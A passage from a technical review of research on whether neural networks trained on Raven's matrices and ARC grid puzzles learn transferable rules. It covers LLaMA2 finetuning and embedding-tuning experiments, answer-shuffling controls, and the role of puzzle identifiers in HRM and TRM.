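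A network that fails with type held out may be in a similar position. It may recognise the shapes and be able to detect progressions, but give too much weight to whether an option's shape matches the row. If so, a few hundred new puzzles might correct this. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the bird in each picture predicted the right label throughout training, so training rewarded the network for recognising it. No training puzzle in A-I-RAVEN rewards a network for tracking a progression in type, so the network may have no such ability to recover.

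Fast learning can also have causes unrelated to rules. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) took a network trained on ordinary photographs and finetuned it on new images with shuffled pixels, which made its learned visual features useless. The pretrained network still learned about as quickly as it did on intact images, while shuffling made a network trained from scratch learn much more slowly. They attribute the benefit to low-level statistics, such as how often each pixel value occurs. *Transfusion* (2019), a study of medical images, found that pretrained weights speed up learning partly because they are better scaled than random ones. The features worth reusing were mostly in the network's lowest two layers.

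These findings mainly concern training speed, whereas the I-RAVEN-Mesh scores measure accuracy after training on a limited number of puzzles. Better-scaled weights alone seem unlikely to explain a gain of 50 points. But DRNet could have gained a lot from having already learned to pick out shapes, sizes and colours, which would leave it only the lines to learn from the new puzzles. To separate this from knowledge of the rules, one could first train it on I-RAVEN's pictures with randomly reassigned answers and see how much of the gain remained. For the networks that failed on A-I-RAVEN, one could retrain only the last layer on a few hundred puzzles in which type follows a progression, then test them on new puzzles in which type follows arithmetic or distribute three. If accuracy rose there too, the networks had probably learned those rules in a form that could apply to type.

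## LLaMA2 finetuned on Raven's matrices written as text

Randomly reassigning answers can also help show what a language model gains from training on Raven's matrices. Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2025) did this in *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?* with LLaMA2, a seven-billion-weight language model that Meta released in 2023. They were following up an experiment in which Gendron and colleagues finetuned LLaMA2 on RAVEN puzzles rewritten as text.

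A network that works from pictures has to learn to tell a pentagon from a hexagon before it can apply any rule to them. Writing the puzzles as text removes this step because the text names each shape. LLaMA2 was also pretrained on a vast amount of ordinary text, so it did not have to learn what a sequence or a comparison is from the puzzles alone.

### From one figure to several

Gendron and colleagues used low-rank finetuning to train LLaMA2 for three epochs on about 9,000 puzzles with a single figure in each picture. The model had to write the letter of the right option, from A to H. They trained a separate copy of LLaMA2 on the symbolic version of the puzzles.

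The researchers made two more test sets to check whether the model had only learned patterns specific to the training set. In one, each picture contains four figures, and in the other, each contains a small figure inside a large one. All the shapes and colours had appeared in training.

| Test puzzles | Untuned | Trained on text | Trained on symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| One figure, text | 13.5% | 97.7% | 96.5% |
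| One figure, symbols | 11.4% | 69.4% | 93.8% |
| Four figures, text | 7.3% | 55.7% | 49.8% |
| Four figures, symbols | 12.1% | 52.2% | 44.2% |
| One figure inside another, text | 0.0% | 53.6% | 76.7% |
| One figure inside another, symbols | 0.1% | 8.5% | 6.4% |

Gendron and colleagues concluded that finetuning had made the model largely insensitive to the notation, but that its other reasoning abilities had not transferred. The model trained on text lost more than 40 points when the number of figures changed, but it still did far better on those puzzles than before finetuning, so much of what it learned must have carried over.

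Calculating the exact share of the gain that transferred would require a copy of LLaMA2 trained on the puzzles with several figures, which Gendron and colleagues did not train. Since no copy could score above 100%, the share is at least 48.4/92.7, or 52%, for four figures written as text, and at least 53.6/100, or 54%, for one figure inside another.

Part of this gain does not come from reasoning. Before finetuning, LLaMA2 solved none of the text puzzles with one figure inside another, though random guessing among the eight options would have solved 12.5%. Gendron and colleagues point out that a language model may write something that is not one of the options, or nothing at all. The first LLaMA model often continued the text with more examples instead of answering the question. A model that learned only to reply with a letter from A to H would have gone from 0% to about 12.5%. If we take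 12.5% as the starting point for both test sets, the minimum shares fall to 49% and 47%.

The untuned model's score also depends on the program that extracts an answer from its output. For the one-figure text puzzles, Gendron and colleagues report 2.6% in their main comparison and 13.5% beside the finetuned scores. Yun and colleagues got 12.9% when they repeated the test. On two other datasets, their scores for the untuned model were 16 and 22 points higher than the earlier ones, and they attribute this to the choice of extraction program.

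Having twice as much to get wrong doesn't explain the size of the drop from one figure to two. If the model handled each figure as reliably as it handled a single one, it would solve 0.977 × 0.977, or about 95%, of the puzzles, but it solved only 53.6%. The model also can't have ignored one of the figures throughout. Each of RAVEN's seven wrong options differs from the right one in a single attribute. If about half of those changes affect the inner figure, a solver who looked only at the outer one would have to guess among four or five options and would be right 20 to 25% of the time, well below the model's accuracy.

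The scores of 8.5% and 6.4% on the symbolic version need a different explanation, because a model that guessed in the right format should get about 12.5%. The same two models solved 53.6% and 76.7% of these puzzles when they were written in words, so they could handle two figures at least some of the time. They probably misread the letters for two figures or replied in the wrong format. Counting the invalid answers would show which of these happened.

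It is also odd that the model trained on symbols beat the one trained on text by 23 points on text puzzles with one figure inside another. Perhaps the text-trained model had learned to expect only one figure because it was trained on thousands of sentences that each described one. Gendron and colleagues evaluated each model once per dataset, so a second training run might narrow the difference.

Finetuning gains transferred much less in a weaker model, the first LLaMA. After training on the one-figure text puzzles, it scored 55.8% on them, but only 5.0% on puzzles with four figures and 0.0% on puzzles with one figure inside another.

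### The same rules in another notation

The table has all the scores needed to calculate the transferred share for the change of notation. Training on symbols raised the score on one-figure text puzzles from 13.5% to 96.5%, and training on the text puzzles themselves raised it to 97.7%, so the transferred share is 83.0/84.2, or 99%. From text to symbols, it is 58.0/82.4, or 70%.

Almost everything LLaMA2 learned from puzzles written as rows of letters also worked on puzzles written as sentences about hexagons, so it must have learned something about how the parts of a puzzle relate to each other, not just which words go together. It could have learned the intended rules, or a way of comparing the answer options that works equally well in words and letters.

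Both teams used RAVEN's original answer options, where a solver can usually find the answer by picking the option with the most common value of each attribute. Yun and colleagues write that they knew of this flaw and kept the dataset because Gendron and colleagues had used it. The flaw may therefore explain part of the near-perfect scores. This is an inference, since neither team reports how well a finetuned LLaMA2 does when given only the options. The shortcut should be easier to find in text than in pictures, because a solver only has to notice the same word in six of the eight options. It could also explain some of the transfer to puzzles with more figures, because RAVEN's program made their wrong options in the same way.

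Gendron and colleagues had a version of the puzzles that could have settled whether finetuned LLaMA2 relied on the shortcut. It leaves out the options, so the model has to describe the missing picture itself. They used it only for models without finetuning. LLaMA2 scored 0.0% on it, and GPT-4 scored 41.0%, compared with 69.7% with the options. GPT-4's drop is not itself evidence of the shortcut, because options also help a model that uses the matrix but has worked out only some of the rules. If LLaMA2 had been finetuned without options and still scored close to 97%, that would have been much stronger evidence that it had learned to use the matrix.

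### New objects and new rules

Gendron and colleagues ran the same kind of test on two other datasets, and the results suggest when finetuning carries over. One was a text version of ACRE, which Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021) based on experiments with young children. In ACRE, some objects make a machine light up and others do not. The solver sees six trials, then has to answer "on", "off" or "impossible to determine" for a new set of objects. Suppose a brown cube turns the light on by itself, and a brown cube and a blue cylinder together also turn it on. The answer for the cylinder alone is "impossible to determine", because the cube could have turned the light on by itself in both trials. A solver who only notices that the light was on whenever the cylinder was there will get this wrong.

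ACRE has two test sets that differ from the training puzzles. The compositional set uses new combinations of shape, material and colour. In the systematic set, the light is on in four of the six trials instead of three. After finetuning on ACRE's text version, LLaMA2 scored 99.7% on ordinary test puzzles, 100% on the compositional set and 99.4% on the systematic set. Guessing would score about 33%.

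The other dataset, Pointer-Value Retrieval, consists of lists of digits. The first digit gives the position of the one to return, counting from zero among the remaining digits. In the list 2, 7, 4, 9, 6, the answer is 9. LLaMA2 reached 72.8% after training on 1,000 such puzzles, and 70.8% when the test lists had digits in positions where they had never occurred in training. Gendron and colleagues then changed the answer to the last digit of the sum of the indicated digit and its neighbour. In the example, 9 and 6 add up to 15, so the answer became 5. Accuracy fell to 9.8%, and was 10.0% when the sum included two neighbours.

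They interpret these results as showing that language models can handle new combinations of familiar things but have difficulty composing new rules. The scores fit that interpretation, but they also fit a model that had learned one fixed procedure very well. Every training puzzle with digits had the same rule, so LLaMA2 could learn to solve them without using the worked examples that came with each puzzle. Under the new rule, a model that kept returning the digit it was pointed to would be right about 10% of the time, when the added digits happened to leave the last digit unchanged. The scores are therefore little evidence of whether LLaMA2 could have learned to infer the rule if the rule had varied in training. Similarly, networks trained on A-I-RAVEN never had to account for the type of shape changing along a row.

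The grid puzzles of ARC were simply too hard. Finetuning on about 400 of them raised LLaMA2's score from 0.5% to 1.0%.

### Tuning only the token embeddings

Low-rank finetuning changes how a model processes its input at every layer where it is applied. To find out how much of that change was necessary, Yun and colleagues froze all of LLaMA2's transformer blocks, the layers that do the processing, and trained only its token embeddings.

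The token embeddings are a table with one vector of numbers for each token in the model's vocabulary. When the word "large" occurs in a puzzle, the model looks up its vector and passes it to the first block. The vector is the same whether the word describes the first picture or option E, so the frozen part of the model has to make any comparison between pictures, as with the adapter in *Input-Tuning*. Training can change the vectors for "large", "huge" and "hexagon" so that the blocks handle them better, but the blocks still perform the same computation on any given set of vectors.

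Yun and colleagues tuned the embeddings separately on the text versions of RAVEN and ACRE, the digit lists, and ARC. They made up to 50 passes through the training puzzles, stopping early if the validation score no longer improved. The resulting models did about as well as models with low-rank finetuning, and sometimes better. Low-rank finetuning solved the RAVEN and ACRE puzzles perfectly. Scores on ARC stayed low with both methods. Yun and colleagues attribute this to the tasks' difficulty and length, since three quarters of them are longer than 2,000 tokens.

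The untuned LLaMA2 had scored no better than guessing on RAVEN. If new vectors for a few dozen words were enough to fix that, the frozen blocks must already have been able to do the necessary computation. This does not show that they acquired the ability from ordinary text.

Yun and colleagues built on *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines* (Lu, Abbeel and colleagues, 2021). Lu and colleagues froze almost all of GPT-2, an older language model, and trained only the input and output layers and some scaling and position parameters. In one case, the trained parameters made up 0.086% of the network. As a control, they did the same with a network whose frozen weights were random.

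| Task | Frozen GPT-2 | Frozen random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling one of five strings of bits | 100% | 75.8% |
| Comparing two strings bit by bit | 100% | 100% |
| Evaluating nested list operations | 38.4% | 34.3% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 98.0% | 91.7% |

Training on language helped with most of these tasks, but the random network came surprisingly close. The transformer architecture therefore accounts for some of what a frozen network can do with well-chosen inputs. Yun and colleagues do not report results for a LLaMA2 with random blocks, so we cannot tell how much of the success on RAVEN came from LLaMA2's earlier training.

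### A head start that survives wrong answers

Yun and colleagues next tested whether embeddings tuned on one puzzle layout help with another. They used three of RAVEN's layouts. "Center-single" has one figure per picture, "2x2" has figures in a two-by-two grid, and "in-center" has one figure inside another. They first tuned the embeddings on center-single, then tuned them for 500 steps on one of the other two layouts. They varied the number of puzzles in this second round, up to a full set of 8,000. For comparison, they also tuned the embeddings of an ordinary LLaMA2 directly on the new layout.

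Because of the first round of finetuning, training on only 80 puzzles of the new layout made the model competitive with a LLaMA2 finetuned directly on all 8,000.

For the control, Yun and colleagues shuffled the answers to the center-single puzzles before the first round. The model saw the same descriptions and still learned to reply with a letter, but the letter was unrelated to the matrix. Training on the shuffled answers gave it nearly the same head start as training on the correct ones. Yun and colleagues call the gap "fairly small", but they show the results only as curves, without exact figures. They conclude that the head start came mainly from practice with the relevant tokens and very little from the logic of the puzzles.

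Shuffling the answers also removes the shortcut through the options, because the most common size and colour no longer identify the option marked as correct. The model therefore could not have learned either the rules or how to count values in the first round. Together, the rules and the shortcut can explain only the small gap between the curves.

After the first round with shuffled answers, the 80 new puzzles were the only ones with reliable answers that the model had been trained on. Even with several passes over them, 80 puzzles seem too few for it to learn from scratch how progressions, sums and sets of three apply to sizes, colours and shapes. The frozen blocks probably already had most of the required ability and needed vectors that let them use it. That may have been the ability to continue a pattern in a row of words, or the much simpler ability to find the most common word in a list,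 which is enough to choose correctly among RAVEN's options. Repeating the second round with I-RAVEN's balanced options would distinguish between these possibilities.

The control does not show that Gendron and colleagues' model transferred no rules either. They tested it on the new layouts without further training. A model trained on shuffled answers could not identify the right letter under those conditions and should score about 12.5%, whereas theirs scored 55.7% and 53.6%. Their low-rank finetuning also changed the blocks, where a model could store a rule much more easily than in its token embeddings. When only the embeddings can change and the blocks already have the necessary ability, the embeddings may have little left to learn about the rules, and so little to transfer.

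The paper's abstract states that this kind of finetuning ["does not necessarily transfer across datasets"], but Yun and colleagues tested a narrower claim, since center-single, 2x2 and in-center all belong to RAVEN. One program generated all three, with the same basic rules and much the same vocabulary. Training on center-single did transfer and helped a great deal, though seemingly for reasons that had little to do with reasoning. Yun and colleagues did not try the embeddings tuned on RAVEN on ACRE, or on matrices from another generator such as PGM, where most of the words would be different. Practice with RAVEN's vocabulary would presumably help less there.

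### A frozen language model that receives pictures

If LLaMA2's blocks can solve text puzzles when given suitable vectors, they might also solve puzzles when the vectors come from pictures. Yun and colleagues tested this on the original, visual version of ACRE. They froze all of LLaMA2, including its token embeddings, and trained a small visual encoder from scratch to turn pictures into vectors that LLaMA2 could take in place of words. They still used the text around these vectors to indicate whether the light was on.

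In the main version, the encoder received each object as a separate image, cut out using the object locations recorded in ACRE. This version scored 95.5% on ordinary test puzzles, 97.5% on the compositional ones and 86.5% on the systematic ones. The untuned LLaMA2, given perfect written descriptions of the same scenes, had scored between 26% and 30%. LRR, an earlier system pretrained on video, scored higher than the main version, with 98.2% on the compositional puzzles and 99.2% on the systematic ones.

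The encoder handled one object at a time, so it could not work out which objects controlled the light. LLaMA2's frozen blocks had to combine the six trials. The result is therefore better evidence about the blocks than a high score with an encoder that saw everything at once.

The help with finding objects mattered a lot. When the encoder received whole pictures, the scores fell to 75.8%, 77.7% and 71.7%. Yun and colleagues accept that each task may need its own such design choices, which makes the method less general.

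The weaker result on the systematic puzzles probably has a cause other than vision. When Yun and colleagues replaced the pictures with exact lists of each object's attributes and processed these with a small network, the model scored 98.3% on ordinary puzzles but still only 84.6% on the systematic ones. In training, the light was always on in three of the six trials, and the model may have come to rely on this. Gendron and colleagues' LLaMA2, with low-rank finetuning on text, lost almost no accuracy on the same split, but the two set-ups differ in too many ways to say why.

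Yun and colleagues also tested the frozen LLaMA2 with a trained encoder on MEWL, a set of nine tasks in which the solver works out what an invented word means from six scenes and then picks one of five descriptions for a seventh. The model scored 99.5% on words for numbers and 100% on words for colours. It scored only 17.3% on words for spatial relations and 19.2% on a task that requires working out what a speaker had in mind, where random guessing gives 20%. Even with exact attribute lists, it reached only 22.3% on the speaker task. That task can be learned, since BERT, a smaller language model, scored 99.8% after finetuning on text descriptions. So tuning the input cannot make the frozen blocks solve every task, which makes their successes more informative.

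### What counts as an abstract reasoner

The two teams agree that the untuned LLaMA2 did badly. They disagree about whether this shows that it cannot reason abstractly.

Gendron and colleagues are interested in systems that can handle situations their makers did not foresee, without human help. By that standard, a model that needs 9,000 training puzzles fails, however well it does afterwards. They also argue that format was not the models' problem. The models seemed to understand the task but miss the pattern. When GPT-4 and other models were asked to write a program that solved a list puzzle, the programs nearly always ran and returned the right kind of answer, but the answer was usually wrong.

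Yun and colleagues reply that it is too strict to expect a system to perform any task on any input without adapting. They compare LLaMA2 to a database that takes SQL queries. Most people would call the database's operations abstract, but nobody would expect them to work on data stored in the format of MongoDB, a different database product, because they are defined over a particular format. On this view, tuning the embeddings translates the puzzles into LLaMA2's format, and the unchanged part of the model does the reasoning.

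The results with shuffled answers give this comparison some support. Finetuning on wrong answers still gave the model practice with the vocabulary, and that was nearly enough to prepare it for new layouts. We would expect this if the main task was translation. If finetuning had mostly taught the model rules, the wrong answers should have ruined that preparation.

But a translator from MongoDB to SQL can be built without training on thousands of correct query results, whereas LLaMA2's embeddings were adjusted to produce correct answers. Yun and colleagues concede that the tuned embeddings might do some task-specific processing as well as translation. They also grant that high scores may show only that the inputs now fit abilities the model already had, which need not amount to general abstract reasoning.

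Experiments with random networks show how much this concession could cover. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze two-layer transformers with random weights and trained only their input embeddings, including those that mark a token's position. The networks reached 100% on adding ten-digit numbers, on checking whether brackets balance and on looking up an item in a long list. Nobody would say that a random network already knew how to add. Training had found a way of encoding the digits for which the random weights happened to produce the right sums. (The general possibility has a proof as well: according to *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026), a suitable prompt can make even a fully random transformer reproduce a standard method of statistical estimation.)

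On a fourth task, adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 199, the same method got 68.3% of the training examples right but only 1.2% of the new ones. Here, training had stored answers in the embeddings instead of finding a procedure. LLaMA2's high scores on new RAVEN and ACRE puzzles rule out that kind of memorising. But tuning may still have selected a procedure that the blocks would never have used otherwise, and the database comparison does not account for this possibility.

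Yun and colleagues' other argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work on when a system has beliefs. A thermostat can control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connects it to a different sensor and switch, because so little inside it depends on what it is connected to. As a system gains richer senses and more ways to act, its inner organisation comes to fit its surroundings, and it becomes harder to reconnect without changing the inside. But if such a system is free to change, it will detect a new environment and adjust to it.

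Yun and colleagues conclude that the thermostat may be the more abstract system, but that adapting well makes a system intelligent in the way people are. They therefore argue against using a language model's performance without adaptation to judge how humanlike it is. They allow that this performance matters to anyone who wants to use one model cheaply for many purposes.

The argument from Dennett is a reason not to treat an untuned score as a measure of humanlike intelligence. It supports LLaMA2 less than it might seem to, because Dennett's system adjusts by itself when its surroundings change, whereas LLaMA2 changed because researchers trained it on thousands of puzzles with answers. The argument also fits poorly with the database comparison, which is used to defend a reasoner that stays fixed while its input changes. Dennett describes one that changes throughout, and Yun and colleagues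 acknowledge that adaptation beyond the input layer would fit his account just as well.

Chollet's definition of intelligence, which Gendron and colleagues quote, falls between the two positions because it allows for adaptation but considers how much training the adaptation takes. By that standard, adapting with 80 puzzles is far better than adapting with 8,000, though the training on 80 came only after long training with the same vocabulary.

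If the tuned embeddings are only a good translation of words like "triangle" and "pentagon", they should work for any rule about shapes, including rules missing from the puzzles used to tune them. One could test this by writing A-I-RAVEN's puzzles as text, tuning LLaMA2's embeddings on those in which the type of shape never changes along a row, and testing the model on those in which it does. If accuracy collapses, as it did for most of the networks trained on pictures, the embeddings must also encode something about the rules of the training puzzles.

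## Small networks trained on ARC puzzles

Yun and colleagues tuned one vector for each token in LLaMA2's vocabulary, whereas the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with 27 million weights, uses a learned vector for each puzzle. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained HRM from scratch, without any text, and reported that it solved 40.3% of ARC's public evaluation tasks with two attempts per task. OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high solved 34.5%.

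HRM is named for its two linked modules, a slow one for planning and a fast one for details. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published in August 2025, found that this design contributed little. An ordinary transformer of the same size, trained the same way, scored within about five points of HRM. Feeding the network's answer back in for correction mattered more, since going from one pass to eight doubled the score. The analysis also raised the question of how much HRM had learned from puzzles other than the ones it was tested on.

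### How HRM learns a rule

HRM trains on 960 tasks: the 400 ARC training tasks, 160 ConceptARC tasks and the 400 evaluation tasks on which it is later tested. For the evaluation tasks, it trains on the demonstration pairs but never on the test outputs. Wang and colleagues made about 1,000 variants of each task by shifting, rotating, flipping and recolouring its grids.

They then split every task into single pairs of grids. Each pair has an identifier made up of the task's name and a code for the variant. During training, the network receives an input grid and the learned vector for its identifier, and has to produce the output grid. Unlike a person solving the task, it never receives the other demonstrations alongside the input.

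Suppose the rule of task 17 is to colour the largest shape red. The network is trained to produce the output of each of the three demonstration pairs from its input and the vector for task 17. In the test, it gets a new input and the same vector. The new grid doesn't show whether to recolour the largest shape, delete the smallest one or mirror the grid. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026), which follows the same procedure, describes the vector as the only channel between a task's demonstrations and its test input.

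A new identifier's vector has not been trained on any demonstrations, so it contains no information about the new task's rule. To use HRM on a new task, one has to train it on that task's demonstrations.

Wang and colleagues told ARC Prize that they had also tried giving the network the other demonstrations as input. This worked well on larger ARC-like datasets, but the puzzle vectors did much better on ARC itself, which has few examples. ARC Prize did not repeat the comparison.

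### Scores on hidden tasks

In ARC Prize's tests on hidden tasks, HRM solved 32% of 100 tasks from ARC-AGI-1 (the original ARC) and 2% of 120 tasks from the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize cites a claimed score of 41% on the public evaluation tasks, while Wang and colleagues' paper reports 40.3%.

HRM also had to train on the hidden tasks' demonstrations, so its 32% score doesn't by itself show how well its training on public tasks carried over to hidden ones. ARC Prize's run combined training and testing and took over nine hours. ARC Prize noted that a model overfitted to the public tasks might have dropped to 10% or less. But because HRM learned the hidden tasks afresh, testing on them could mainly show whether Wang and colleagues had tuned its design and settings too closely to the public tasks. The public and hidden tasks may also differ in difficulty, which could explain some of the nine-point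 drop.

### Training without the other 560 tasks

ARC Prize next trained HRM on the 400 evaluation tasks alone, leaving out ARC's training tasks and ConceptARC. The public score fell from 41% to 31%. ARC Prize concluded that most of HRM's performance came from fitting the tasks used in the evaluation, and that learning from other tasks had limited benefit.

ARC Prize's summary misleadingly describes this fitting as "memorizing solutions". HRM never saw the test outputs, and memorizing the demonstrations would not be enough to produce the right output for a new input. For each task it solved, HRM must have learned something from the demonstrations that also worked on another grid.

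Some of the 31% may also come from training on the evaluation tasks together. If twenty of them involve finding the largest shape, training on each could help with the other nineteen. ARC Prize acknowledged this and proposed training a separate network on each task, but did not have time to try it. It guessed that the score would be about 21%.

The ten-point drop shows only how much the other tasks add when the network already has 400 evaluation tasks to learn from. It doesn't follow that the evaluation tasks contribute just the remaining 31 points. If ARC Prize had removed the evaluation tasks instead, the score would presumably have fallen from 41% to about zero, because their identifiers would have had untrained vectors.

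### Replacing the identifier in the Tiny Recursive Model

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network with seven million weights that repeatedly revises its answer. TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, again with a separate vector for every variant of every puzzle.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, December 2025) tested a publicly released TRM after replacing the puzzles' identifiers, in one condition with the same "blank" identifier for every puzzle and in another with a random one for each. It also compared TRM's usual procedure, a vote over 1,000 variants of each test puzzle, with a single attempt at the original version.

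| Identifier | Vote over 1,000 variants | Tasks solved (pass@1) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | 40.00% |
| Correct | No | 29.25% |
| Blank | Yes | 0.00% |
| Random | Yes | 0.00% |

Roye-Azar and colleagues conclude that TRM depends strictly on the correct identifier. They suggest that the identifier's vector works like a key that retrieves a task-specific program, which the shared network then runs. They present this as a hypothesis because they did not examine the network's internal computation.

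The zeros alone are weak evidence against TRM's ability to infer rules. A person who saw only the test input, or saw it with another puzzle's demonstrations, would also fail. The result counts against one possible shortcut, recognising a familiar task from its input grid. If TRM had relied on that, it should have solved at least a few puzzles with a blank identifier.

The puzzle vectors also contain far more learned numbers than the network that uses them. Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning*, counted about 876,000 vectors of 512 numbers each for ARC-AGI-1. These 448 million numbers are more than 98% of everything TRM learns, but the usual figure of seven million weights excludes them.

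*Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (McGovern, 2025) reports that these vectors differed about as much between variants of one task as between different tasks. One would expect a puzzle and its mirror image to have more similar vectors, so the vectors do not seem to describe rules cleanly.

Voting accounted for 10.75 of TRM's 40 points. It helps because a network that makes a mistake on one rotation or colouring of a puzzle may get most of the others right. With HRM, ARC Prize found that having more of these variants in training mattered more than having more votes in the test. It got nearly the full score with 300 training variants per task and came within 4% of it with 30.

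Repeated revision added little by comparison. The released TRM solved 38.25% of tasks after its first round and 40.50% after its fourth. Roye-Azar and colleagues tested only this trained model, so other versions might gain more from the later rounds.

### Training on one task at a time

In *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) ran an experiment similar to the one ARC Prize had proposed, but with TRM instead of HRM. For each of the 400 evaluation tasks, they trained an untrained copy of the network on that task's demonstrations and their variants. They repeated this with copies that had first trained on ARC's 400 training tasks, and ran both versions of the experiment with Vision ARC too.

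In the table, "short" training uses 51 variants of each task, and "long" training uses 1,001. For a task with three demonstrations, that makes about 15,300 and about 300,300 training examples, counting repeats. The last column gives the best result from four ways of training on the other tasks first.

| Network | Training on the task itself | From scratch | After ARC's training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
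| TRM | Short | 2.38% | 31.87% |
| TRM | Long | 19.63% | 37.50% |
| Vision ARC | Short | 26.12% | 34.88% |
| Vision ARC | Long | 35.50% | 39.25% |

TRM scored 19.63% when trained from scratch, close to ARC Prize's guess of 21%. Training on other tasks first raised the score by almost 18 points. The copies with and without this earlier training had the same long test-time training on each evaluation task, so the difference is a fair measure of what transferred.

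The gain is larger than the ten points in ARC Prize's experiment, probably because HRM could still learn from all the evaluation tasks together. The 400 remaining tasks may have covered much of what HRM would have learned from the 560 missing ones. *How to Train Your HRM* also reports an advantage from learning tasks together, and recommends spending at least twice as much test-time computation on finetuning with all tasks as on specialising a network for each one.

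Vision ARC gained much less. In the long condition, it scored slightly worse with two of the four ways of training on other tasks than it did without such training. The benefit therefore depends heavily on the network. Each score comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two mean little, but TRM's gains are far larger than that.

TRM may have transferred fairly elementary knowledge. McGovern suspects that much of what a network learns from one task that helps it with others concerns grid sizes and colours, not transformations. This would fit TRM's huge gain when it had little time to learn each task. To check, one could first train TRM on the same grids with outputs shuffled between tasks, then give it the usual training on each evaluation task. Any remaining gain could not have come from the original rules.

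The amount of training on other tasks also matters. When Zhao and colleagues added generated examples of ARC's training tasks, an HRM-like network's score on the evaluation tasks rose from 60.0% to 78.5%. None of the added examples came from the evaluation tasks, so the gain must have come from the extra training on other tasks. Such networks may therefore be capable of more transfer than ARC Prize's experiment found.

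### Teaching a trained network new puzzles

The 2025 ARC Prize competition allowed only about 3% of the computation needed to train TRM from scratch, so McGovern trained it beforehand on 1,280 public tasks and finetuned it on the hidden tasks' demonstrations during the competition. It scored 6.67% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks after 12,500 training steps, compared with roughly 750,000 in ordinary training. Other submissions of the same pretrained model scored as low as 3.33%, or four tasks fewer.

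He also compared several ways of adapting a TRM trained on ARC-AGI-1 to the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks. Training only the new puzzle vectors solved almost no tasks, and adding low-rank finetuning of the shared network did not help much. Finetuning all the weights worked far better, with or without first training only the vectors.

One possible explanation is that the shared network lacked the procedures that the new tasks required. Another is that it had some of them, but training failed to find vectors that would call them up. Zhao and colleagues provide evidence for the second explanation. In their design, a puzzle has one vector p, and the network calculates the vector v for each variant as

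v = (1 + γ) × p + β

where the multiplication is done number by number, and γ and β depend only on how the grids are rotated, flipped and recoloured. In TRM, each variant has to learn a separate vector from its own few pairs. Here, all the variants of a puzzle help to train the same 512 numbers.

Zhao and colleagues trained this network on ARC-AGI-1, froze the shared weights and trained only the new vectors on the demonstrations of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-2 tasks. It solved 39.7% of 233 tasks from the training set and 10.8% of 114 from the public evaluation set. Adding a small extra vector for each variant raised these scores to 43.6% and 12.2%. The scores were 19.7% and 4.5% with the usual separate vectors.

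The frozen network could therefore carry out the rules of many tasks it had never trained on. Frozen LLaMA2 similarly succeeded with tuned token embeddings, as did Vision ARC when Deliège and colleagues tuned only its task embedding.

Building a vector out of parts can even help with identifiers that had no training of their own, though the gain so far is small. Zhao and colleagues trained networks on 1,500 rules for updating a grid, such as those in Conway's Game of Life. For each rule, the networks learned to predict the grid after only one number of updates (one, two, four or eight) and were tested on the others. A network with a separate vector for every combination of rule and number of updates solved none of the test puzzles. One that combined a vector for the rule with a vector for the number of updates solved 3.7%.

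### Whether fitting a task counts as inferring its rule

Some researchers regard training on a task's demonstrations as part of solving it. Cole and Osman (2025) argue in *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater* that the solver is the network together with its training algorithm. In their example puzzle, the answer is the colour of the one line that does not cross any others. A solver might first choose the colour of the thinnest line, because this fits the first few examples. Training on the demonstrations can expose the mistake and lead the network to a different rule, much as a person would reconsider.

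Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, similarly compare training a network's weights to writing a program for an ARC task, running it on the demonstrations and improving it until it gets them right. They describe HRM and TRM as learning a task from its own examples alone, but neither network obtained its published scores that way. When TRM did learn from a task's own examples alone, it scored 19.63%.

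The description does fit CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 weights from Liao and Gu's *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025). They trained it on one puzzle at a time, with no training on any other puzzle, yet it solved 20% of the evaluation tasks. The training searches for the shortest description of the puzzle, which favours a simple rule over a list of separate grids. Liao and Gu's design also helped, since Wang and colleagues describe the network as carefully built for ARC, but it still had to learn each puzzle's rule from the demonstrations.

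Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (*BDH-CQ*, 2026) argue that HRM and TRM cannot learn an unfamiliar rule just from being shown examples. Their network, BDH-CQ, reads a task's demonstrations one after another and then answers without changing its weights. It has no puzzle identifiers, and its training did not include the evaluation tasks' demonstrations. It solved 29.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks in two attempts.

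In a further test, Engdahl and colleagues made up new colour rules, such as replacing red with blue and green with yellow, and showed them to the network only through demonstrations. The network produced all 96 test outputs correctly. Since the rules were new and the network's weights stayed fixed, it must have inferred the rules from the demonstrations.

BDH-CQ's 29.5% is lower than HRM's 41% but is better evidence of transfer, because its puzzle-solving ability before it processes the demonstrations comes only from its design and from training on other puzzles, including large collections of generated ones. BDH-CQ also needs less than a second for a new task on a modern GPU, while the long version of TRM's training takes about 23 minutes per task on an older one. This speed is a major advantage by Chollet's standard of efficiency, though BDH-CQ's earlier training counts against it.

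ARC provides a task's demonstrations so that the solver can work out the rule, and the test output stays hidden. Fitting the demonstrations is therefore still not a shortcut in the sense used so far.

A network can still learn a rule that works for the test input and fails on others, and most ARC tasks have only one test input. ConceptARC tasks have three. Engdahl and colleagues found that BDH-CQ got about two thirds of the individual outputs right in ConceptARC's copying tasks, but got all three right in only two of the ten tasks. For HRM and TRM, one could write a program that generates perhaps 50 new inputs for each evaluation task they solved, and test the networks on these inputs with the same identifiers. A network that had learned the full rule should get nearly all of them right without further training.

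## Vision ARC tested on other grid-puzzle datasets

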